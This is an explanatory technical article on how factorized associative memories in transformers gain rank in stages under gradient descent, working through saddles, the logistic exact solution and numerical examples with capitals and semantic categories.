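# Stage-by-stage rank growth in factorized associative memories trained by gradient descent

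## Associative memories stored in a product of matrices

An associative memory is a matrix that maps one item's vector to the vector of an associated item, for instance the vector for "France" to the vector for "Paris". Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, contain many matrices that researchers interpret as associative memories. Most of these are products of two matrices, and training both changes the course of learning. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. If both matrices start near zero, it tends to build up their product one or a few directions at a time, with long pauses in which the error barely changes. A matrix's rank is its number of independent directions, so the product gains rank in stages. Researchers study which pairs the matrix stores first, why the pauses occur,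 and how much of this pattern appears in real language models.

### Storing pairs as outer products

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token x has an embedding vector e(x), a list of d numbers that represents it as an input, and each token y has an unembedding vector u(y) that represents it as a possible answer. An association is a pair (x, y) for which the memory must recall y when given x.

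The outer product u(y)e(x)ᵀ stores one association. It is a d-by-d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u(y) times the j-th entry of e(x). Multiplying it by a vector v gives u(y) scaled by the inner product of e(x) and v. An input of e(x) therefore returns the answer u(y) scaled by the squared length of e(x), while an input orthogonal to e(x) returns the zero vector.

To store many associations, one adds up their outer products, each with a weight c:

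W = Σ c(x, y) u(y)e(x)ᵀ

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes the weight matrices of a transformer in this form. Each answer's score is the inner product of its vector with W times the input vector, and the memory recalls the answer with the highest score.

Suppose a training set has six examples: France–Paris three times, Japan–Tokyo twice and Kenya–Nairobi once. Let the input vectors be e(France) = (1, 0, 0), e(Japan) = (0, 1, 0) and e(Kenya) = (0, 0, 1), and the answer vectors u(Paris) = (0, 1, 0), u(Tokyo) = (0, 0, 1) and u(Nairobi) = (1, 0, 0). Each set is orthonormal, meaning that every vector has length 1 and any two in the set have inner product 0. One outer product per example gives

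W = 3 u(Paris)e(France)ᵀ + 2 u(Tokyo)e(Japan)ᵀ + 1 u(Nairobi)e(Kenya)ᵀ

which is the matrix with rows (0, 0, 1), (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Multiplying W by e(Japan) picks out the second column, (0, 0, 2), and the scores are 2 for Tokyo and 0 for the other two cities. Kenya works as well, with a score of 1 for Nairobi against two zeros.

Orthonormal vectors limit the memory to d inputs, because d dimensions have room for only d mutually orthogonal directions. Real vocabularies are much larger, so random vectors are usually used instead. Two random vectors of length 1 have an inner product on the order of 1/√d, so the stored pairs interfere with one another only slightly. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that with random vectors some W can store N associations with distinct answers once d² exceeds N by logarithmic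 factors. If W has rank m, m·d must exceed N by logarithmic factors instead, so each extra unit of rank makes room for roughly d more associations.

### Modes, rank and stable rank

The singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a weighted sum of outer products of orthonormal vectors, W = s₁q₁r₁ᵀ + s₂q₂r₂ᵀ + …, with positive weights in descending order. The weights are called singular values, and each q and its r are a pair of singular directions. The example W already has this form, with singular values 3, 2 and 1.

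One pair of singular directions can store more than one association. For example, if France and Germany both have the answer "euro" with weight 1, the memory is u(euro)(e(France) + e(Germany))ᵀ, which equals √2 times the outer product of two unit vectors.

The most important matrix for training is the input-answer correlation matrix, the average of u(y)e(x)ᵀ over the training examples. For the six examples above, it is W/6, with singular values 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A mode is a pair of left and right singular vectors of this matrix, and its strength is the corresponding singular value.

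The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so the example has rank 3. Dropping the weakest direction pair leaves rank 2, and the input Kenya then produces a three-way tie at zero. But a different matrix of rank 2 would still recall every fact. If each right answer scores 2/3 and each wrong one −1/3, the table of scores has rank 2 and the right answer always scores highest. Because rank is a count of directions, it is at best a loose guide to the number of facts in the memory.

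Rank is also awkward to measure, because a singular value of 0.001 adds as much to it as one of 3. Stable rank is a smoother substitute. It is the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of all squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values) divided by the square of the largest singular value. For singular values of 3, 2 and 1, it is 14/9, or about 1.56. Replacing the 1 with 0.001 lowers it to about 1.44, and three equal singular values give exactly 3. Stable rank can also fall when no direction has disappeared. If the largest singular value doubles from 3 to 6 while the others stay at 2 and 1, it drops to about 1.14.

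### Gradient flow and saddles

Gradient descent moves in finite steps. Gradient flow is its limit as the step size goes to zero, a smooth path that theorists can analyze with differential equations. For example, a memory might be a single number w that should equal 1, with loss ½(1 − w)². Starting from w = 0, ten steps of size 0.1 bring w to 0.651, a hundred steps of size 0.01 bring it to 0.634, and gradient flow over the same total time brings it to 0.632.

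The same number can be written as a product, w = ab, with a and b trained instead. The loss is ½(1 − ab)², its slope with respect to a is −b(1 − ab), and its slope with respect to b is −a(1 − ab). Both slopes are zero at a = b = 0, although the loss there is 0.5 and the best possible loss is 0. Moving to a = b = 0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.490, while moving to a = 0.1 and b = −0.1 raises it to about 0.510. A point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction is called a saddle. There is no saddle when w is trained directly, and the slope at w = 0 is −1, so training makes progress from the first step.

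Near the saddle, each factor grows at a rate proportional to the other, so growth is slow while both are tiny. Under gradient flow from a = b = 0.01, the product is only 0.0007 when the single number reaches 0.63, and it passes one half at about time 4.6. If the factors start at 0.0001, it passes one half at about time 9.2. This time grows with the logarithm of 1/α, where α, the initialization scale, is the typical size of the factors' entries at the start.

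A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes, and a stage is a plateau together with the drop that ends it. A larger memory can go through several stages because it has several saddles. In the capitals example, suppose the two factors store France–Paris perfectly and have no component along the other modes. The gradient is again zero, and the loss can fall further only if both factors grow together along the Tokyo mode. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, proved more generally that wherever a narrow network has a point of zero gradient, a wider network of the same design has one that computes the same map. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is training that passes near one such saddle after another, with a plateau at each and a fast drop between them.

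### Where a transformer multiplies trained matrices

A transformer keeps a running vector for every position in the text. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, and MLP blocks (two-layer networks) transform each position's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites these operations to make the matrix products explicit.

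| Product | What it sets | Inner width |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix times value matrix, in each head | What the head writes, given the token it looks at | Head width, often 64 or 128 |
| Key matrix times query matrix, in each head | Where the head looks | Head width, often 64 or 128 |
| Unembedding matrix times embedding matrix | The part of the next-token scores that depends on the current token alone | Width of the running vector |
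| Second MLP layer times first, with a nonlinearity between | What the block adds to each position's vector | Typically four times the width of the running vector |

The inner width is the dimension that the two factors share, and the rank of their product cannot exceed it. One reason to keep the factors separate is to store fewer weights. If the running vector has 4,096 numbers and a head has width 128, the output and value matrices together have about one million weights, while their product would have nearly 17 million.

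The output-value matrix is the closest match to the memory W. In one construction by Nichani and colleagues, the key-query matrix makes a head attend to the subject and relation of a question ("France", "capital") and ignore filler tokens, and the output-value matrix then maps those tokens to the candidate answers. They also showed that an MLP block can store the facts instead. An MLP block contains a nonlinearity, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, so no single matrix describes it and statements about rank apply to it only loosely.

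The product of the unembedding and embedding matrices is a special case because its factors are the token vectors themselves. Elhage and colleagues found that this product tends to capture pairs like "Barack" and "Obama". When the token vectors are trainable, their arrangement can store associations without a separate matrix between them. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) call this geometric memory and contrast it with a lookup matrix over arbitrary fixed vectors.

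*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) offers some evidence that training on ordinary text produces association matrices. It uses the leading terms of the gradient to express the output, value and query-key matrices as combinations of three token-to-token maps (which token follows which, which tokens are interchangeable, and which occur in the same longer context). These maps matched the weights of trained transformers.

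### Merged and factorized memories

A merged memory is a single matrix W that training updates directly, while a factorized memory is a product W = AB in which training updates both A and B. If the inner width is at least d, the two can express the same maps, since A can be set to the desired W and B to the identity matrix. Many theoretical papers therefore merge the factors to simplify the algebra.

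Merging the matrices into a single W removes the saddle. Bietti and colleagues point out that training the merged W is a convex problem when the token vectors are fixed and the loss is the standard cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer), so every point of zero gradient is a minimum. *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* reports that unequal token frequencies and correlated embeddings still make a single memory module oscillate, and that large steps can turn the oscillations into spikes in the loss. These oscillations and spikes have a different cause from the plateaus of a factorized memory.

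The factorized and merged forms can also reach different solutions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer attention model on an abstract version of a task in which 80 people live in 20 cities, four to a city, and everyone in a city speaks its language. The training data give every person's city but the language of only one person in four. With an inner width equal to the full width of 128, both forms reached zero training loss, but only the model with separate output and value matrices inferred the missing languages. The theory, which assumes a fixed attention pattern, attributes this to the norm that gradient descent favours in each form. A merged matrix tends toward the smallest Frobenius norm, which leaves the entries for unseen pairs at zero. A factorized one tends toward the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, and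 using one direction for both a city and its language keeps that sum small.

*Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024) proves that factorized training does not always minimize the nuclear norm. In some cases of matrix completion, where the task is to fill in a matrix from some of its entries, training can drive every norm toward infinity while the rank falls essentially to its minimum. Low rank therefore seems to describe the outcome of training more generally than minimal nuclear norm does. Small initial weights tend to produce low rank even when the inner width does not limit it.

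These results concern the end of training, but merging factors also changes the path. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) showed that the loss dropped abruptly once when the key and query matrices were merged, and several times when they were separate. Even with both the key-query and output-value pairs merged, a transformer still contains a product, because each head multiplies its attention weights by the output of its output-value matrix. Nichani and colleagues merged both pairs and still found a plateau, during which their model used the relation ("capital") and ignored the subject ("France").

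### The claim under examination

The product of two matrices trained from small initial values should gain rank in steps, with a plateau before each step. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) made this claim for transformers in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, each stage lasts for a time proportional to log(1/α) and adds at most one to the rank of one attention product. They also reported gradual rank growth in vision and language transformers that did not meet those assumptions.

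The evidence comes from mathematics, experiments on small models, and measurements on trained transformers. A theorem, or an exact solution such as the one for a two-matrix memory, can establish why a pause occurs and how long it lasts, but only for a simplified model, often one without nonlinearities, and for a very small α. Experiments on small models can separate the effect of the product from the effect of the data by changing one thing at a time, for instance by merging two factors and leaving the data alone. They don't show whether the effect of the product is large enough to matter in a language model.

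Measurements on trained transformers address that directly, but they are harder to interpret. Practical training does not start near zero, and the random initial weights may already have high rank, so researchers track the rank of the change from the initial weights. Even when that rank rises, the rise does not establish the cause. When the three-capitals memory is trained as a merged matrix from zero, by gradient flow on the squared error, its stable rank climbs smoothly from 1.56 to 3 only because the frequent pairs approach their targets sooner, and there is no saddle along the way.

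## The exact solution for a two-matrix memory

The capitals memory is simple enough that one short formula gives the strength of every fact at every moment of training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found the formula in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for linear networks with two weight matrices, which compute the same thing as a factorized memory. The length of each pause depends on how often a fact occurs in the data and how close to zero the factors start.

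The setting is deliberately plain. Each input i has one answer, which no other input shares. The input vectors eᵢ are orthonormal, so are the answer vectors uᵢ, and input i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the training examples. (Shared answers and correlated inputs complicate the picture and come up in the next section.) The loss is the squared error, weighted by frequency:

L = ½ Σ pᵢ ‖uᵢ − ABeᵢ‖²

A memory that returns zero for every input has a loss of ½, since the frequencies sum to 1 and each answer vector has length 1. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) also assumes orthogonal embeddings and facts of unequal frequency, but it trains a merged memory with cross-entropy. Squared loss makes the solution below exact.

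### From two matrices to one equation per association

Two matrices summarize the data. C = Σ pᵢuᵢeᵢᵀ is the input-answer correlation matrix, and D = Σ pᵢeᵢeᵢᵀ records how often each input occurs. Under gradient flow the factors obey

dA/dt = (C − ABD)Bᵀ

dB/dt = Aᵀ(C − ABD)

where t is the number of training steps times the step size. The bracket is the error that remains. Each factor moves at a speed set by that error times the other factor, as in the single-number memory.

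These equations conserve the difference AᵀA − BBᵀ. Multiplying the first on the left by Aᵀ or the second on the right by Bᵀ gives the same matrix, Aᵀ(C − ABD)Bᵀ. The matrices AᵀA and BBᵀ both change at a rate equal to this matrix plus its transpose, so their difference keeps its initial value throughout training.

When each factor is a single number, g and h, the conserved quantity is g² − h². Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network*, use this case to show that training follows a fixed hyperbola in the plane of g and h instead of roaming freely. The product w = gh then satisfies

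dw/dt = p√(c² + 4w²)(1 − w), with c = g² − h²

If the factors are equal, c is zero and w grows in proportion to its size, so a small product grows slowly. If one factor starts at 1 and the other at 0, then c = 1 and the product grows at rate p from the start. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved the matrix version of this problem for whitened inputs and initial weights where the difference between the two matrices is a multiple of the identity. They also found that a large imbalance between the factors removes the slow start.

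Factors with AᵀA = BBᵀ are balanced, and they remain so. Small random factors are nearly balanced, because both matrices are tiny. The exact solution also needs the factors to be aligned with the data. Take orthonormal vectors rᵢ in the inner dimension, one per association, and let

A = Σ √aᵢ uᵢrᵢᵀ and B = Σ √aᵢ rᵢeᵢᵀ

The product is AB = Σ aᵢuᵢeᵢᵀ. From here on, a is the strength of one association in the product. The association is absent when a = 0, and the memory returns exactly the right answer vector when a = 1.

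For aligned factors the remaining error is Σ pᵢ(1 − aᵢ)uᵢeᵢᵀ. Multiplying it by Bᵀ gives Σ pᵢ(1 − aᵢ)√aᵢ uᵢrᵢᵀ, which has the same form as A. No term mixes two associations, so each one evolves as if the others did not exist. The factor component √a grows at rate p(1 − a)√a, and the strength itself obeys

da/dt = 2pa(1 − a)

This is the logistic equation, which is also used to model a population that grows until it fills its habitat. The coefficient 2 appears because training changes both factors.

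Alignment is a strong assumption because an aligned start gives every right answer a small positive score and every wrong answer a score of zero. By the highest-score test, the memory therefore recalls all its facts before training begins, and the strength a measures how strongly it stores a fact it already recalls. With random factors, training must also find the right directions, which a later section covers.

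Saxe and colleagues checked the formula in simulations with 32 orthogonal inputs, each paired with a list of 1,000 features. Linear networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well. Networks with a tanh nonlinearity did too, although Saxe and colleagues cautioned that this result probably depends on the task. Their main derivation assumes whitened inputs, meaning that every input direction has the same variance. This would make all the frequencies equal in a memory with orthonormal inputs. An appendix extends the solution to inputs whose directions of variation match those of the task, which covers unequal frequencies.

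### Waiting time and rise time

The solution of the logistic equation is

a(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/a₀ − 1)e^(−2pt))

where a₀ is the strength at the start. It is easier to read in terms of the ratio a/(1 − a), which simply grows as e^(2pt) from beginning to end. The time to get from one strength to another is the logarithm of the factor by which this ratio must grow, divided by 2p.

To reach half strength, the ratio must grow from about a₀ to 1, so the wait is very nearly ln(1/a₀)/(2p). During the rise from 10 to 90 per cent of full strength, the ratio grows from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. This takes ln(81)/(2p), or about 2.2/p, regardless of a₀. Replacing a₀ by its square doubles the wait and leaves the length of the rise unchanged, so if a₀ is small enough, any rise looks sudden compared with the wait before it.

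The initialization scale α describes the entries of the factors, and a₀ describes their product, so in the aligned memory a₀ is roughly α².

Actual training takes finite steps, and for this case Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, proved upper and lower bounds on the strengths. Both bounds have the same logistic shape as the exact solution. For an association with p = 0.5, a₀ = 0.000001 and a step size of 0.1, the bounds place the halfway point between about 135 and 154 steps, and gradient flow predicts 138.

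### Three capitals

Suppose France–Paris makes up 50 per cent of the training examples, Japan–Tokyo 30 per cent and Kenya–Nairobi 20 per cent. The table shows when each fact reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent of full strength. The last column is for a merged memory that starts from zero.

| Association | Frequency | Factorized, a₀ = 0.000001 | Factorized, a₀ = 0.01 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France–Paris | 0.5 | 11.6, 13.8, 16.0 | 2.4, 4.6, 6.8 | 0.2, 1.4, 4.6 |
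| Japan–Tokyo | 0.3 | 19.4, 23.0, 26.7 | 4.0, 7.7, 11.3 | 0.4, 2.3, 7.7 |
| Kenya–Nairobi | 0.2 | 29.0, 34.5, 40.0 | 6.0, 11.5, 17.0 | 0.5, 3.5, 11.5 |

With a₀ = 0.000001, each fact is more than 90 per cent complete before the next reaches 10 per cent. The loss is ½ Σ pᵢ(1 − aᵢ)², half the total frequency of the facts still missing. It starts at 0.5, drops to about 0.25 after France is learned, to about 0.1 after Japan, and finally to 0.

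The plateau near 0.25 is easy to see on a plot, but the one near 0.1 looks more like a bend. At its steepest, the loss falls by 0.075 per unit of time in the first drop, 0.027 in the second and 0.012 in the third. Its slowest rate is about 0.005 on both plateaus, so the drop after the plateau near 0.1 is only two or three times as steep as the plateau itself. Starting from 10⁻¹² would make this plateau easier to see, because the half-times would double to 27.6, 46.1 and 69.1 while each rise would take as long as before.

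With a₀ = 0.01 the plateaus disappear, apart from a brief slow start. Japan reaches 10 per cent before France is halfway, and Kenya reaches 10 per cent before France reaches 90. The loss falls fastest at about time 4, then more and more slowly. An initial value of 0.01 is not especially large, since the factor components then start at 0.1, a tenth of their final size.

### How small the start must be

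For the more frequent of two facts to reach 90 per cent before the other reaches 10, the logistic solution requires

ln(1/a₀ − 1) > ln(9) · (r + 1)/(r − 1)

where r is the ratio of their frequencies. France and Japan separate if a₀ is below about 0.00015, and Japan and Kenya if it is below about 0.00002. The condition gets much harder to meet as r approaches 1. Two facts whose frequencies differ by only 10 per cent need a₀ of about 10⁻²⁰, and facts of exactly equal frequency rise together from any equal start, so that a single stage adds several directions to the product.

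Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, proved that this sensitivity is specific to products of two factors. In their model, each learned value is a single weight raised to a power, which corresponds to the number of factors. As the target values get closer together, the largest initialization that still separates the stages shrinks exponentially with two factors but only polynomially with three or more. For three factors and target values 10 per cent apart, their bounds put this threshold between roughly 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ of the smaller target. They concluded that with only two factors, distinct stages are possible but hard to see in practice. This matters for transformers because the matrix products inside an attention head have two factors each.

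The frequencies of facts in real text fall off gradually. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied tasks whose frequencies follow a power law. In one of their main examples, the k-th most common task occurs in proportion to 1/k^1.6, so the ratio between neighbouring frequencies approaches 1 as k grows. In a factorized memory with these frequencies and a₀ = 0.000001, the five most common facts are learned one by one, but the sixth has passed 10 per cent before the fifth reaches 90. Later rises overlap more and more. A memory with thousands of facts could therefore follow the logistic formula exactly and still show only a handful of distinct stages.

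Nam and colleagues also tested the formula outside linear models. They trained two-layer nonlinear networks on five parity tasks, each of which required determining whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The networks had to discover which bits mattered, a step the formula leaves out, so the researchers added one constant to slow the predicted learning. They fitted the constant to a network trained on a single task, and the adjusted formula then predicted when networks would learn each of the five. A transformer gave an equivalent result. This is fairly good evidence that frequency sets the timing in nonlinear networks too, at least when the tasks don't overlap.

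### The same data in a merged memory

A merged memory W obeys dW/dt = C − WD. When it starts from zero, it stays a weighted sum of the outer products uᵢeᵢᵀ, and each weight satisfies

da/dt = p(1 − a), with the solution a(t) = 1 − e^(−pt)

The factor a that slowed the early growth of the factorized memory is absent here. Every association starts to rise immediately, at a rate equal to its frequency. The loss is a sum of decaying exponentials, so it falls fastest at the start and has no plateaus.

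But the order is the same. France reaches half strength at time 1.4, Japan at 2.3 and Kenya at 3.5. The ratios between these times are also the same, because half-times in both memories are inversely proportional to frequency. The factorized memory with a₀ = 0.000001 takes about ten times as long to bring each fact to half strength. So for this kind of data, learning common associations first is not evidence of factorization.

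An association takes the same time to rise from 10 to 90 per cent in both memories. That time is ln(9)/p in the merged memory and ln(81)/(2p) in the factorized one, and the two expressions are equal. Factorization changes the shape of the rise and adds a long wait before it. The drops in the loss look abrupt because the loss changes so little before them.

The two memories do differ in how strong the other facts are while one is rising. When France reaches half strength in the merged memory, Japan is already at 0.34 and Kenya at 0.24. In the factorized memory with a₀ = 0.000001, they are at 0.004 and 0.0003. The stable rank of the factorized product is close to 1 when France is in place, about 1.84 at time 27, and 3 at the end. In the merged memory, the stable rank climbs smoothly, as before.

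Both ways of measuring rank can mislead here. Counting the singular values above one half gives the steps 1, 2, 3 in both memories, so the count does not distinguish them. Stable rank depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values. If the three strengths start out equal, stable rank is 3 at time zero, however small they are, and falls to nearly 1 before it rises.

Whether factorized and merged memories learn modes in the same order depends on the data. In general, a factorized memory learns modes in order of their strength in the correlation matrix C, and a merged memory learns them in order of how much the inputs vary along them. In the capitals example both quantities equal p, but they can differ if the answer vectors have different lengths. Suppose the first input has frequency 0.6 and an answer vector of length ½, and the second has frequency 0.4 and an answer vector of length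 1. The merged memory gets halfway with the first input at time 1.2 and with the second at 1.7. The strengths in C are 0.3 and 0.4, however, so the factorized memory with a₀ = 0.000001 gets halfway with the second input first, at time 17.3, and with the first at 21.9.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, treat the extreme case of whitened inputs. A single matrix then learns every mode at the same rate, and only the two-matrix network learns the strong ones first, so in this case the order does come from factorization. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, let the variance differ between inputs while every target has the same size, as in the capitals example. Their plots show the same contrast as the table above, with the single-layer curves all rising from time zero at different speeds and the two-layer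 curves rising one after another.

When there are many facts, a smooth loss curve does not distinguish the two-factor memory from the merged one. For frequencies proportional to 1/k^1.6, Nam and colleagues derived a loss that falls as time to the power −0.375 in the two-factor model. The merged memory has the same exponent because the error on a fact depends on time only through the product pt in both models.

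### The plateaus as saddles

The rate 2pa(1 − a) is zero when a is 0 or 1. Any combination of absent and complete facts is therefore a point where the gradient vanishes, which gives eight combinations for three capitals. Only the one with all three facts is a minimum. The other seven are saddles, and the product there has rank equal to the number of facts it contains. (Strictly, each combination is a whole family of points, since the inner directions rᵢ can rotate without changing the product.)

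From a small, equal start, training passes near only three of the seven saddles: the empty memory (loss 0.5), France alone (0.25), and France with Japan (0.1). A memory with Japan and Kenya but not France would also have a loss of 0.25, so the loss at a plateau does not by itself identify which facts the memory contains, or even its rank.

Near a saddle, a missing association has a strength close to zero that grows as e^(2pt), and this growth determines how quickly training leaves the saddle. The association's components in the two factors grow as e^(pt) if their signs match and shrink as e^(−pt) if their signs are opposite. At the empty memory, all three associations are missing, and their strengths grow at rates of 1.0 for France, 0.6 for Japan and 0.4 for Kenya. With France in place, the fastest remaining rate is Japan's 0.6, and with France and Japan in place, only Kenya's 0.4 remains.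 Lejay and colleagues list escape times near saddles among the open questions for linear networks in general, but in the aligned memory these times follow directly from the frequencies.

Growth away from a later saddle begins well before training reaches that saddle. By the time France reaches 90 per cent, Japan has grown by a factor of nearly 15,000, to 0.015. Because of this early growth, Japan's half-time comes only 9.2 units of time after France's, although it is 23.0 units after the start of training.

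A saddle of this kind, where the loss curves downward in some direction, is called strict. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, recount the known result that linear networks with two weight matrices have only strict saddles. Networks with three or more matrices also have non-strict saddles, including the point where all the weights are zero. In their experiment on five-matrix networks trained with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, training soon left the neighbourhood of a strict saddle but often stayed near a non-strict one for many epochs.

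The waiting time contains a logarithm because the saddle is strict. Growth near a strict saddle is exponential, so a millionfold increase takes only 13.8/(2p). For a balanced product of three factors, the general equation of Saxe and colleagues gives a wait of roughly 1/(p∛a₀). France would take about 200 units of time to reach half strength from 0.000001 with three factors, compared with 13.8 with two.

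If the inner width is smaller than the number of facts, the memory cannot hold them all, and training ends with some facts missing. Saxe and colleagues note that only the combination of the strongest modes is stable among those that fill the available width. For example, a memory of inner width 1 that holds only Japan is at a saddle, even though it has no free direction for another fact. Its single inner direction can turn from Japan towards France, and a small tilt towards France grows at an initial rate of about 0.11. If the memory holds only France instead, any small tilt towards another fact shrinks to zero.

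### Regression of rising rank

Gidel and his coauthors also interpreted the plateaus as successive solutions to reduced-rank regression, the problem of finding the matrix with the smallest squared error among all matrices of rank at most k. For one-to-one associations, the solution keeps only the k most frequent facts. The plateau at 0.25 is therefore the lowest loss that any rank-1 matrix can reach, and the one at 0.1 is the lowest for rank 2.

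The matrix with the lowest squared error does not always recall the most facts. The earlier rank-2 matrix with scores of 2/3 and −1/3 recalls all three capitals, but its loss is 0.167. Training pauses near a matrix with a lower loss, 0.1, in which Kenya's answer has almost no strength.

To make the connection exact, Gidel and colleagues let the initial values shrink to zero. They write the initial components of the factors as e^(−δ), so that a₀ = e^(−2δ), and measure time in units of δ because every wait would otherwise become infinite as δ grows. In these units, the half-time of a mode of strength σ converges to 1/σ, and the rise takes a vanishing fraction of that time. In the limit, each mode's learned strength is a step function that jumps at 1/σ. For the capitals, the jumps come at 2, 3.33 and 5. Between the k-th jump and the next, the product equals the solution of the rank-k problem.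 A merged memory has no steps in this rescaled time, since it learns all its facts at time zero.

The theorem assumes exactly two factors, a squared-error loss, a starting point aligned with the singular vectors of the correlation matrix, and distinct mode strengths. A version for finite steps holds if the step size is small compared with both the largest strength and the gaps between neighbouring strengths. For the three capitals, any step size below 1 is small enough.

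The inputs must also vary, at least approximately, along the same directions as the modes. Orthonormal inputs with one answer each satisfy this exactly. Gidel and colleagues allow a small mismatch, but their bound on the resulting error grows as the exponential of time squared. To control this error as the waits get longer, they require the mismatch to vanish faster than e^(−δ²). The theorem is therefore of little use for a fixed dataset with some mismatch, which stays the same as the initial weights shrink.

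They measured the mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1 for three collections of labelled images. It was 0.028 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.030 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 0.17 for a reduced version of ImageNet. The corresponding departure from whitened inputs, the assumption in the main solution of 2013, was about 0.7 for all three. Shared directions therefore describe these datasets much better than equal variances do, although the fit is noticeably worse for ImageNet.

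A separate experiment used linear models trained to reproduce artificial data with 20 dimensions and five underlying components, each with half the variance of the one before. The two-matrix model learned the components in nearly separate steps, while the single-matrix model learned them together.

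## Which associations are stored first

In the capitals example, each mode is a single fact, so the memory learns the most frequent fact first. In most data, associations overlap. For example, France and Germany share a currency, and birds share most of their properties with other birds. A factorized memory still learns the strongest mode of the correlation matrix C first, but that mode may combine several associations or separate one group of them from another.

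### Growth near zero

While both factors are tiny, the product AB is negligible next to C, and the equations of gradient flow shrink to

dA/dt ≈ CBᵀ and dB/dt ≈ AᵀC

A mode of strength s has an answer direction q and an input direction v, with Cv = sq. The vector g = Aᵀq is the part of A that writes along q, and h = Bv is the part of B that reads along v. Both are vectors in the inner dimension, and they obey dg/dt = sh and dh/dt = sg. Their sum grows as e^(st) and their difference shrinks as e^(−st). Even when the factors start out random, g and h therefore become nearly equal, and the mode's strength in the product grows as e^(2st).

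Frequencies, shared answers and vector lengths affect this early growth only through s. Small differences in s compound. When one mode has grown a millionfold, a mode with half the s has grown only a thousandfold, so the product is close to rank 1 by the time it is large enough to affect the loss.

### Four inputs with one answer

Suppose there are five inputs, each with frequency 0.2, and the first four share an answer u while the fifth has its own answer u′. Then

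C = 0.2 u(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)ᵀ + 0.2 u′e₅ᵀ

The sum of four orthonormal vectors has length 2, so the shared mode has strength 0.4 and the fifth association has strength 0.2. With an initial strength of 0.000001 in the product, the shared mode reaches half its final size at time 18.1 and the fifth association does so at time 34.5. The memory therefore stores four associations together, using one unit of rank, in about half the time it takes to store the fifth. Between these times, the loss stays near 0.1 and the memory outputs almost nothing for the fifth input.

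All five associations are equally frequent, so a merged memory learns them at the same speed, and each reaches half strength at time 3.5. The order in which the factorized memory learns them therefore comes from factorization, unlike the order of the capitals.

In general, m inputs of frequency p with the same answer form a mode of strength p√m. Doubling the frequency of every input doubles the strength, while doubling the number of inputs raises it by only 41 per cent. A group can therefore make up most of the data and still be stored second. If the four inputs have frequency 0.15 each and the fifth has 0.4, the group makes up 60 per cent of the examples but has a strength of 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the single fact. The single fact reaches half strength at time 17.3 and the group at 24.2, even though storing the group lowers the loss by 0.3 and storing the single fact lowers it by 0.2.

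So gradient flow does not always take the largest available improvement first. A procedure that does so fits the best rank-1 map, subtracts it from the target outputs, and repeats. *One Rank at a Time* (Alizadeh Vandchali, Liao and Kyrillidis, 2025) uses a classical theorem on low-rank approximation to show that this procedure recovers the singular directions of the outputs in order of strength. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, gradient flow from a small start learns them in the same order. With the unequal frequencies above, the procedure would fit the group first. It also finishes each component before starting the next, and errors in early components spread to later ones. Gradient flow works on all the modes at once, with the weaker ones lagging behind.

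### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Answers can also overlap without being identical. In a 2019 paper on semantic development, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli trained linear networks to list the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The paper's *Supplementary Information* gives the data for one simulation, which has seven properties: one shared by all four items, one shared by the two animals, one shared by the two plants, and one unique to each item.

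None of the modes is a single item or a single property. The strengths below assume that each item is an input with frequency 1/4. The half-times come from the solved model with an initial strength of 0.000001.

| Mode | Strength | Half-time |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items have in common | 0.66 | 11.2 |
| Animals against plants | 0.43 | 16.6 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.25 | 27.6 |
| Oak against rose | 0.25 | 27.6 |

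The memory distinguishes animals from plants well before it distinguishes one animal from another. Its rank grows by four in three stages, because the last two modes are equally strong and are learned together.

Such partial knowledge produces temporary mistakes. The value for "salmon can fly" should be 0. The common mode and the animal mode each add 1/4 to it, and the canary–salmon mode eventually subtracts 1/2. At about time 20, the canary–salmon mode has barely grown, so the value is 0.48, nearly the same as for the canary. It later returns to 0. The total error falls throughout, even while this value is rising. Saxe and colleagues proved that the values in a single matrix trained on whitened inputs never move away from their targets in this way. In this example, a merged memory that starts from zero keeps the value at 0 throughout training.

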